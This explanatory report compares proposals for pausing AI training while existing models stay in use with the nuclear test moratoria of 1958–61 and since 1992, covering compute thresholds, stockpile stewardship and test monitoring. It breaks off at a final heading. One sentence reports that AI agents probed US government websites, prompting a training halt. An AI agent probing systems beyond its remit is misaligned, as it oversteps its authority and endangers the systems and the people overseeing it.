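# Precedents for freezing technology development while existing systems stay in use

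## What it means to stop development but keep using what exists

A development freeze halts a step needed to make new or stronger versions of a technology, but lets people keep using the versions that already exist. A freeze intended to be temporary is a moratorium, whether it is voluntary or required by law. The nuclear powers of the day stopped testing from 1958 to 1961 but kept their weapons, as did the United States when it stopped testing again in 1992. Biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) in 1974 and 1975. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld funding from some gain-of-function research, which here means experiments likely to make a virus more transmissible or more harmful.

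Advocates of a pause in artificial intelligence cite halts like these as precedents. Many of them want a training-only pause, in which developers would stop training stronger models while those already released stayed available. The practical question is whether a society can stop making stronger models and keep the ones it relies on.

### Making a model and running it

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights using a very large body of data until the model predicts that data well. Developers then use post-training to change how the model behaves or what it can do, for example to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or solve harder problems.

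Inference is running a finished model to do work, such as answering a user's question. The computer uses the model's parameters to calculate the answer but doesn't change them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its legal definition of training on this distinction. It defines a "training run" as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, so writing a better prompt is not training, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

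Training and inference use the same kind of chip, but the traffic between chips differs. In a large training run, groups of chips work on separate batches of data and must keep exchanging their corrections to the weights. Groups that only answer questions have little to exchange with one another. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an early version of the same treaty, Scher (2025) suggested that inspectors could throttle the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips, which would severely slow a large training run but barely affect inference. Scher left open how large the groups should be and whether the method would still work if training across distant machines improved.

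A training-only pause appears not to affect users on the day it begins, because a company that stops work on its next model still has the file for its last one. OpenAI did not have to delete anything when it halted training in September 2026, its second such halt in three months according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. An order to halt use, however, affected customers at once in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. The office of US Representative Ted Lieu identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the legal basis as export control.

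### What the proposals provide for models in service

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 27,000 people had signed by early May of that year. It called on all laboratories to halt "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted researchers to make existing systems safer and more accurate, and denied wanting "a pause on AI development in general". They looked forward to an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy what it had already built.

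All of that assumes that GPT-4 and its contemporaries stay in service, but the letter has no clause protecting or withdrawing released models. It also sets no rule for an improved GPT-4. Making a model safer often means post-training it, and a model that becomes more accurate and robust may also become more powerful. Brookings raised a related objection at the time in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*: a moratorium might cover only the training of large systems, or it might also have to cover techniques that let developers get the same power from smaller systems or less training.

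The campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept GPT-4 as the threshold and added numerical limits. Its proposal covers general AI systems with more than 10¹² parameters, systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps), and systems that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety. An international agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, as well as deployments. The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

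The proposal contains nothing about models already in service, and its deployment rule can be read two ways. "Only allow deployment of models after no dangerous capabilities are present" may apply only to new releases, in which case existing models could stay in use. Or it may apply to any model that a company offers to the public, including one that has been on the market for a year. Under the second reading, a pause on training would also require a review of every model on the market.

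*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a member of PauseAI, proposes to "temporarily halt the training of AI models beyond a certain computational threshold", which it contrasts with oversight after deployment. But the controls it proposes act on chips, which both train and run models, and they include hardware changes for "restricting model deployment". A government that installed such controls to stop training would also be able to shut off the use of models.

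Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, give by far the fullest account of how development could stop while existing systems stay in use. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty, centred on the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It comes with a promise of "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". According to the commentary on the articles, data centres may go on "running old models", and there are "legitimate reasons" to run existing services such as "(extant versions of) ChatGPT". The promise therefore covers the versions users already have, but not later ones.

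The draft also limits changes to old models. It counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, and no such run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly a thirtieth of the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in 2025. On their figures, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 together in 2025, would take about ten weeks to use up the allowance. The limit probably leaves room for a good deal of repair to an existing model, but much less for rebuilding it.

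By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these had openly released weights, which anyone can copy. Scher and colleagues would permit continued use of existing models partly because they accept that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", but they think it is feasible to prevent large modifications.

Permission to keep using existing models has two conditions. The first is that inspectors can confirm a data centre is doing only permitted work. If they can't, its owner must switch the AI hardware off, and users of a legal model would lose it along with everything else on those machines. The second, more fundamental condition is that nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. In the talk, Scher summed up the rule as "no big AI training, but you're allowed to do inference", and said it applied only under that condition.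 The treaty paper likewise says that governments must control inference as well once a model exists that could cause catastrophe simply by running, or could do much of the work of AI research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models fell short of that. Anyone starting a freeze later would have to reassess this, which is one of several reasons why the distinction between training and use may not hold.

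Most of this literature leaves open how much a company may alter a model that it is allowed to keep running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set limits on training compute, and only the treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a hard limit on post-training.

The summary of the American bill of September 2026 also doesn't say whether ordinary models could keep running during its pause. In that summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose "pausing advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has written rules and set up reviews of models. Senator Sanders objected that society lets companies "make these products even more advanced" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), which suggests that the pause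 is aimed at future models rather than present ones. But the permanent ban on superintelligence covers deployment as well as development, and its definition includes a system that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so some models already in use might fall under it. The agency would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so its work would involve existing models from the start. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

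### Installed base, maintenance and substitution

Suppose a government bans the manufacture of new gas boilers but lets households keep the ones they have. The boilers already in homes are the installed base, the systems built and in use when the freeze begins. Servicing them each year and replacing their valves and pumps is maintenance, the work that keeps the installed base safe and usable without the halted step, which here is making new boilers. Buying electric heaters, or fitting a thermostat that gets more warmth out of the old boiler, is substitution, progress by a route that the freeze does not cover.

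A ban on new gas boilers that lets people keep their existing ones seems to cause little trouble in its first winter. Its later effects depend on details the ban does not mention, such as where replacement valves are made. If they come from the same production line as new boilers, the ban unintentionally ends maintenance, and existing boilers will wear out. If they are made elsewhere, the old boilers may last for decades. Substitutes can make the ban easier to live with, but they can also defeat its purpose. Electric heaters would help a government worried about gas supplies, but not one worried about the load on the power grid.

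For AI, the installed base includes both the models that companies run for customers and the weights that anyone can download. Maintaining it includes correcting faults and blocking newly discovered ways to misuse a model, and some of that work involves training. Pause advocates themselves worry about substitution. PauseAI warns that some "runtime innovations could drastically change what can be done with existing models". Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years into a freeze would achieve what required nine times as much computation at the start. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as training.

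### Five questions for each precedent

The historical halts are useful to the AI debate only if one examines the specific arrangements behind the word "moratorium". Five questions cover most of what one needs to examine.

1. **Which step stopped?** A ban on test explosions is not a ban on building warheads, and a ban on pre-training is not a ban on post-training. The narrower the step, the more room for substitution.
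2. **What stayed in use?** In some cases this was a large stock of working equipment, and in others hardly anything.
3. **Who depended on it?** Users with power and money will pay for upkeep. They may also press for the halt to end if upkeep fails.
4. **How did they maintain it without the halted step?** This is the question that the AI proposals mostly pass over.
5. **How did the halt end, or what replaced it?** The 2023 letter had a minimum term of six months. PauseAI would wait "until we know how to build them safely", the Sanders bill until an agency has rules, and Scher and colleagues possibly for decades.

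The conditions for ending a freeze have had little study. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) observed that nobody has made clear what conditions should allow governments to relax limits on AI, and surveyed existing international agreements for possible ones. Brookings, in its reply to the 2023 letter, predicted that a six-month pause would end in a dispute between people who wanted to extend it, people who wanted to lift it and people who wanted different rules.

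Of the historical halts, only the nuclear ones left a large stock of existing systems on which governments depended. Those governments had thousands of warheads, built their defence policy around them, and had good reason to check whether the weapons would still work. The biologists of 1974 had no such stock. They suspended research on a new technique, and no product made with it was on sale. Scientists likewise studied the viruses in the gain-of-function dispute in laboratories, and no public service relied on them for its daily operation. The biological halts can therefore show how people chose a step to stop and how they agreed to start again, but they show little about how to maintain existing systems during a halt.

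Even a close precedent would not prove that a freeze would work. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests in a 1974 treaty as a precedent for their own cap on training, but they write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

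## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped exploding nuclear devices, but they continued to design, build and deploy warheads. Designers used test explosions to find out whether a warhead design worked. Once they knew it did, a factory could produce thousands of copies without exploding any of them.

### What a test explosion was for

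Most tests helped to develop new weapons. A thermonuclear warhead has two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives squeeze a few kilograms of plutonium or uranium until a fission chain reaction starts. Energy from the primary then compresses and heats the fuel in the second stage until it fuses. In the later 1950s American designers made primaries smaller and lighter by "boosting" them with a few grams of the heavy hydrogen gases deuterium and tritium. As the core heats up, the gas fuses and releases a burst of neutrons, which causes much more fission. According to *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987), boosting works only at around 100 million degrees. If the boost falls short, the primary may be too weak to ignite the second stage. No laboratory could reproduce these conditions, so designers had to fire a device to find out whether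 its primary would boost properly.

Other tests checked safety. A warhead is "one-point safe" if setting off its chemical explosive at a single point, as a bullet or a fire might, would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. More than a third of American tests of boosted primaries up to 1958 checked for this, according to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), a defence of testing by three managers at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The military also used nuclear explosions to learn how radiation and electromagnetic pulses would affect its missiles and communications.

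Checking weapons already in service was a small part of nuclear testing. From 1970 to 1985, the United States conducted about 20 tests a year but justified only eight in total by the need to correct defects in stockpiled weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues think a similar number were used to judge how serious such defects were. Inspectors found most faults by taking warheads apart.

A halt to testing limited new designs and some repairs, but not production. President Eisenhower acknowledged this when he proposed the halt in August 1958. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, he said that a suspension of tests was "not, in itself, a measure of disarmament or a limitation of armament" and would matter only if it led to further agreements.

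### Three years without tests

The Soviet Union announced a halt on 31 March 1958, having just finished a series of tests, but resumed that autumn because the United States and Britain had kept testing. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume testing. Britain made a similar offer the same day. Talks were due to open in Geneva on 31 October, and the American laboratories hurried to finish testing before then. They fired 29 devices in October, four of them on the last day, according to Wikipedia's *Operation Hardtack II*. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, and then all three countries stopped. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, protested that these last Soviet tests took place after negotiations began.

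The following summer the United States extended its pledge by two months, to 31 December 1959, and Britain did the same. Time reported that the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did. Two days before the American pledge ran out, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but promised to give notice first. Weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue in the meantime.

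From January 1960, the United States refrained from testing without a pledge. On 13 February France, which had not joined any of the pledges, exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held off for another year and a half. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of about 45 explosions in 65 days, including the most powerful ever set off. The United States resumed underground testing in Nevada on 15 September and began a large atmospheric series in April 1962.

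Over those three years the American arsenal more than doubled, from 9,822 warheads at the end of 1958 to 24,111 at the end of 1961, according to the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group. Most of the growth was in shorter-range weapons, which went from 4,122 to 17,237. Strategic warheads, those for long-range bombers and missiles, rose from 5,700 to 6,874. NRDC's figures are probably a little high, because its table gives 27,297 warheads for 1962, while the official count in the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) is 25,540. Even with an error of that size, the arsenal would have more than doubled.

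### What happened to the warheads in service

In 1958, the United States had 18 warhead designs in its stockpile. During the moratorium it retired one and added seven, according to Miller and colleagues. Once testing resumed, the laboratories concluded that four of the 24 designs then in service had problems that only further tests could resolve.

Soon after the halt began, new analysis suggested that the B28, a thermonuclear bomb just entering service, might not be one-point safe. The government slowed deliveries drastically, and the Strategic Air Command paused missions in Europe. Designers solved the problem by switching production to a safer version, which they could do only because they already had data from an earlier test.

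The designers of the W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, had no such data. They had not managed to make its primary one-point safe before testing stopped, so they added a mechanical device that kept the warhead safe until it was armed. Such devices were in use elsewhere, and the designers were confident in this one. But it corroded, and in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, it would no longer arm fully. A large fraction of the Polaris warheads would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. The laboratory eventually replaced the primary with a one-point-safe design and certified the change with a test.

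In 1959, two explosions at the Los Alamos laboratory killed six people and showed that the chemical explosive in the W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, was too easy to set off. Los Alamos substituted a safer, slightly weaker explosive and checked the redesign with computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists trusted the result so much that they did not test the warhead immediately after the moratorium ended. The W52 entered service in April 1962. When they later tested one, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield, too little to be of military use. Within three months they had redesigned the warhead again and tested the new version successfully.

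The most widespread fault came from aging. Radioactive materials in a warhead decay at a known rate, but designers had misjudged how much this would affect performance. An aged B43 bomb and an aged W45, a warhead for several smaller weapons, each gave half the expected yield. Five other designs raised the same concern. Changing the maintenance schedule was often enough to fix the problem, but Miller and colleagues argue that without tests the military might have kept some weapons in service beyond their useful lives.

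Los Alamos found a way to investigate one kind of fault during the halt. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists remove part of a warhead's plutonium or uranium and detonate the chemical explosive around what remains. This produces only a trace of fission, and scientists count the neutrons to tell how far the explosive has compressed the core. Von Hippel and colleagues put the nuclear energy release at less than that of one kilogram of TNT. Thorn and Westervelt (1987) report in *Hydronuclear Experiments* that the work helped to identify one-point safety problems in several weapons of the time. Some repairs had to wait until full testing resumed. Whether the experiments broke the moratorium depends on what counts as a test, which no treaty had defined.

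### Did the faults prove that testing was necessary?

In the 1980s these old failures became evidence in a dispute over a permanent test ban. Jack Rosengren, a former weapons designer, argued in 1983 that past experience showed a ban would make the stockpile less reliable. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, examined Rosengren's examples in *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren Report* (1986). The two exchanged replies, and in 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore to let Kidder study the question more thoroughly. The laboratory's director agreed and also commissioned a separate report from Miller. Livermore produced both reports in October 1987, and they reached opposite conclusions.

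Kidder's main argument, in *Stockpile Reliability and Nuclear Test Bans* (1987), was that the W45, W47 and W52 had not been adequately tested before they entered service. If that is right, their failures are a reason not to field new designs during a halt, but are little evidence of whether a country can keep designs it has already tested well. In *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), Kidder reviewed the 14 troubled designs that opponents of a ban most often cited, and found that they had little if any bearing on the stockpile of 1987.

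Miller and colleagues replied that people judge a weapon "thoroughly tested" in hindsight. Experts had believed each of these weapons was adequately tested when it entered service. A design usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests over its life, too few to cover every temperature, age and form of handling. One-third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed tests after deployment, and in three-quarters of those cases testing revealed the problem. They also warned that the laboratories had started to lose skilled staff after only three years without tests, and that repairs made without nuclear tests still depended on the judgement of people with test experience.

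The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, later mostly agreed with Kidder. Their *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* found that almost all the problems cited either could be corrected without a nuclear test or arose because designers had tested too little during development. All the failures had appeared within three years of a weapon's entry into service. The National Academies also thought that a lack of new weapons to design hurt recruitment more than a lack of tests did. That explanation fits 1958 to 1961 less well, since the laboratories had plenty of new designs to work on.

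Kidder's argument is stronger than Miller's on the W47 and W52. Both were new weapons whose designers had made a change they could not test at the time, and they could have tested the W52's change before the weapon was fielded. But the W52 also supports Miller to some extent, because a safety problem forced the change, and a warhead already in service could need a new explosive for the same reason. The ageing fault is even harder for Kidder to dismiss, since it raised doubts about the B28, which was based on tests completed in 1956. A test of an aged B28 warhead then confirmed that the existing maintenance procedures were sound, so the defect was less serious than feared. Without that test, the military would have had to accept the uncertainty.

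### Why the halt collapsed

The moratorium was meant to give negotiators time to write a treaty, but they never agreed on how to verify one. Instruments can detect an underground explosion by the tremor it makes, but a small one is hard to tell from an earthquake. Experts from both sides agreed on a monitoring system in the summer of 1958, but Secretary of State Christian Herter later recalled that they had data from hardly more than one underground explosion (State Department, *Memorandum of Meeting*, December 1959). During 1959, opponents of a ban showed that a country could in theory muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavern, and later experiments confirmed this. Detecting a muffled explosion would require instruments inside the other country, which the Soviet Union refused to allow for many years.

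By the end of 1959 each side was blaming the other's scientists. Eisenhower accused the Soviet experts of refusing to seriously consider the evidence on seismic detection. Harold Brown, a Livermore physicist and adviser to the American delegation, cabled Washington that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to the summary in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Brown evidently softened his view later, and in 1986, after serving as Secretary of Defense, he endorsed a treaty limiting tests to five kilotons.

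The Soviet Union must have prepared for its 45 explosions in 65 days while it was still observing the halt. The United States had meanwhile taken apart most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific, and found it slow and painful to rebuild. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of documents on the period, describe domestic pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium so that the laboratories could test small battlefield weapons. The pledges did not require either side to allow inspections of its test sites, so a government could prepare to resume testing without breaking its word.

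### The treaty of 1963

Two years of heavy testing separated the moratorium from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which covered fewer kinds of test. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy pressed for an agreement to reduce tension with the Soviet Union and respond to public fear of radioactive fallout. Negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 hoping to ban all tests, but again failed to agree on how to monitor underground ones. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side was much more confident that it could detect the other's tests. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October.

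The American military made its support for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty conditional on continued testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for four "safeguards", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring of the Soviet Union. Kennedy gave the Senate written assurances on all four, which helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

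Underground testing proved a very good substitute, though it could not replace some experiments on weapon effects, such as studies of the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion in near space. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, credited tests since 1963 with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missile systems possible. Without those missiles, he said, the country's weapons would have been "at best" a fraction as effective against defended targets. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests was expensive and mattered less and less. President Ford reduced this readiness to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred further spending on it in 1993.

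## The American halt to nuclear testing since 1992

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal, and the United States continued to test underground for another 29 years. It exploded its last device beneath the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. The halt began as a nine-month pause that the president did not want. It has now lasted more than ten times as long as the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and the country has kept thousands of warheads throughout.

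### How Congress stopped the tests

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had already tried once to start a joint halt. He suspended Soviet tests from August 1985 through 1986, but the Reagan administration did not follow, and the Soviet military pressed him into resuming, according to von Hippel's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan vented through the surface, and public anger forced the site to close. The Soviet Union moved its testing to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where it conducted only one test, in October 1990, despite international protests. In October 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union broke up, Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium. Boris Yeltsin extended it and asked the United States to do the same.

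Members of both parties in Congress responded with a bill for a one-year halt. After some changes it became the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which its sponsors attached to a bill funding energy programmes. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 32 in August 1992, and the House by 224 to 151 on 24 September, the day after the last test. President George H.W. Bush very reluctantly signed it on 2 October.

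The law banned all tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 until 30 September 1996, and Britain, which had no test site of its own, could take part in three of them. After that date it banned testing "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead, and the president had to certify to Congress that a reliability test was vital to national security. Congress thus ended tests for new weapons at once and gave the laboratories four years to finish any tests they needed to maintain old ones.

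### The bargain with the laboratories

The laboratories asked for all 15 tests. In the spring of 1993, officials brought Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's new energy secretary, a list of six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. O'Leary astonished her staff by not signing it. At a meeting, the laboratories had to defend the list in front of outsiders, including von Hippel and Ray Kidder, the physicist who had disputed Livermore's case for testing in the 1980s.

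The list did not fit the law well. The only new safety feature on it was a less sensitive chemical explosive for the warheads on submarine missiles, and the Navy had already refused it. Such explosives can make a warhead bigger and heavier, which shortens the missile's range. As far as von Hippel could tell, the laboratories also had no specific doubts about the reliability of any weapon. Two of the outsiders nevertheless wanted tests for political reasons. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, thought the Senate would not approve a test ban treaty without the laboratory directors' support, and that the directors would want their tests first. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence, wanted Britain to be able to test.

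O'Leary was plainly unconvinced. Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, then said the laboratories could change their position if they received "as much funding for not testing" as they had received for testing. Von Hippel traces the stockpile stewardship programme, which keeps American warheads in service without test explosions, to that remark. The secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed O'Leary's conclusion, but Clinton accepted it.

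Clinton announced on 3 July 1993 that the moratorium would continue. He conceded that more tests could make warheads somewhat safer and more reliable, but thought the gain too small to justify encouraging other countries to test. He said that if another country broke the moratorium, he would direct the Department of Energy to prepare to test and ask Congress for approval. Within about two months, American satellites detected China preparing a test. China continued testing until 1996, but the United States did not resume. This was consistent with Clinton's promise, which was only to prepare and to ask for approval.

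The weapons laboratories remained well funded after testing stopped. According to von Hippel, who joined the White House science office that September, a National Security Council official made the budget office provide at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme and gave the laboratories great freedom in how to spend it. Livermore received a $3.5 billion laser facility, which also secured the future of the laboratory, which some officials considered redundant after the Cold War. By 2019 the weapons budget, adjusted for inflation, was well above its Cold War level, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 per cent. Von Hippel blames part of the growth on poor management. In June 2026 a House committee approved $32.76 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme along with other nuclear work (Salem, 2026,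 *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi’s and others*).

Continuing to fund the weapons laboratories after testing stopped was expensive but probably necessary. They were the only institutions that could tell a president whether the warheads still worked. If they had lost half their budget along with their tests, they would have had a strong incentive to report that the warheads no longer worked.

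### The 1996 treaty and its safeguards

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996 and opened it for signature on 24 September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The United States interprets this "zero-yield" standard as forbidding any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows because each splitting atom causes more than one other to split. Scientists may still compress plutonium with chemical explosives as long as any chain reaction dies out. The United States had conducted 34 of these subcritical experiments by May 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

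The moratorium of 1958 left open whether hydronuclear experiments count as tests. Under the zero-yield standard, they do if the reaction becomes supercritical, even briefly. But the treaty's text does not define a nuclear explosion, and the National Academies have warned that Russia and China may consider such experiments legal.

Clinton came out for a zero-yield treaty in August 1995, on six conditions. They updated the "safeguards" that the Joint Chiefs had demanded in 1963, and they are the fullest written record of the bargain. The Congressional Research Service reprints the version that the Senate considered in 1999. In substance, the United States would:

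1. run a stockpile stewardship programme, with a broad range of experiments, to maintain high confidence in its warheads;
2. keep modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes that attract and retain scientists;
3. keep the basic ability to resume testing;
4. continue research on how to monitor the treaty;
5. keep improving its intelligence on other countries' nuclear arsenals and programmes;
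6. withdraw from the treaty if the president decided that only testing could restore high confidence in the stockpile. The secretaries of defence and energy would report on its condition every year.

Stockpile stewardship now replaced the aggressive programme of underground tests that had been the first safeguard in 1963. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the chiefs supported the treaty "with the safeguards package".

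The 1999 safeguards never became binding, because the Senate rejected the treaty they belonged to, but the government carried out much of what they required. Congress had already established the stewardship programme in 1993. The laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command assess the stockpile each year. The government also aims to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, a target Clinton set in 1993. Environmental and safety rules account for more of that delay than missing equipment, and a president could waive the rules by declaring a national emergency.

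### Who gained from stopping then

The country that has learned the most from nuclear testing gives up the least under a test ban. By its own count, the United States had conducted 1,054 tests, more than half the world's total, including 24 jointly with Britain. The Soviet Union had conducted 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each. Supporters of the treaty in Washington cited this lead, arguing that a ban would stop Russia and China from developing more advanced warheads and stop newer nuclear states from developing advanced ones at all.

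In November 2025, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, made the same case against resuming tests. He argued that Russia and China are behind because they have tested less and have weaker computer tools, and that they would try to catch up if the United States started testing again. Axios' *U.S. will start testing nuclear bombs after three-decade hiatus, Trump says* (2025) likewise noted that China could test weapons it is developing if the moratorium ended.

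In the early 1990s the American laboratories argued that cruder Russian warheads would survive a test ban better than American ones, which were designed for as much explosive power as possible per kilogram and so had little margin for error. The laboratories wanted to develop sturdier replacements, and pursued the idea until 2008. By then most of the American nuclear establishment had concluded that the existing designs were well enough understood to last indefinitely without tests. Engineers had also widened the margins by adding more boost gas. The United States did have a lead, but it could rely on that lead only because its program for maintaining warheads without tests worked, which nobody could be sure of in 1993.

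The halt also did not cap the size of arsenals. The US government expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had the most left to learn from testing, never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and all three have tested since 1996.

### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997. It needed 67 votes, but on 13 October 1999 it received 48, with 51 senators voting against and one voting "present".

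Opponents of the ban argued that other countries could test secretly and gain a military advantage while the United States kept its word. They also said that only testing could prove that American warheads would work, and that allies who doubted those warheads might build nuclear weapons of their own. Jon Kyl, who led the opposition, had argued in the House in 1992 that the country had to test its nuclear deterrent for as long as it kept one. Supporters replied that the ban would limit other countries' weapons development, strengthen American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear arms and make secret tests easier to detect.

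Timing also hurt the treaty. The Arms Control Association (2012), an American group that campaigns for the treaty, acknowledges that the stewardship programme was only a few years old and had few results to show. Kyl had quietly collected promises to vote against the treaty, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, allowed little time for debate. The Senate adopted the safeguards unanimously, and Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, said he had no problem with them. Although the bargain had won over the Joint Chiefs, it did not persuade enough senators to approve the treaty.

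American testing did not resume after the vote. By then there was hardly any legal barrier, because the 1992 law lifted its ban if a foreign state tested after September 1996, and India did so in May 1998. The moratorium has since depended on each president's choice, and no president found a reason to end it. The annual assessments kept finding the warheads safe and reliable, and in 2012 the National Academies judged that the country was better able to maintain them without testing than they had expected a decade earlier. Linton Brooks, who ran the NNSA under George W. Bush, said in 2011 that in recent years he had "never met anybody" who advocated seeking permission to test again.

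That consensus later weakened. In 2020, officials in the first Trump administration debated conducting a nuclear test to pressure Russia and China in arms talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). They did not conduct one, but the administration dropped the long-standing American policy of seeking ratification.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

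### How to detect a test

The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. Of its 337 planned stations and laboratories, 307 were running in February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that manages the network. Seismic stations record tremors in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound waves in the ocean, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

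The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The CTBTO notes that this threshold is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and that the network detected all six North Korean tests. At known test sites, where seismologists can compare a new signal with records of old explosions, the threshold may be as low as a few tonnes.

One of two remaining weaknesses is decoupling, which means muffling a test in a large cavern. It already troubled negotiators in 1959. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a National Academies finding that a cavity in salt once made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock the factor is more like 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne explosion could look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. A country planning such a test could not be sure of the factor in advance, so it would risk being detected.

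The second weakness is that the treaty does not allow site inspections, which could settle a doubtful case, until it is in force.

How much small secret tests matter depends on what a country can learn from them. The National Academies concluded that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety checks and with simple, low-yield fission weapons. Between 100 tonnes and a kiloton, a country could also work on better implosion designs. An earlier National Academies review judged that the limits a test ban places on other countries' weapons far outweighed anything they might gain from very small secret tests.

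### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

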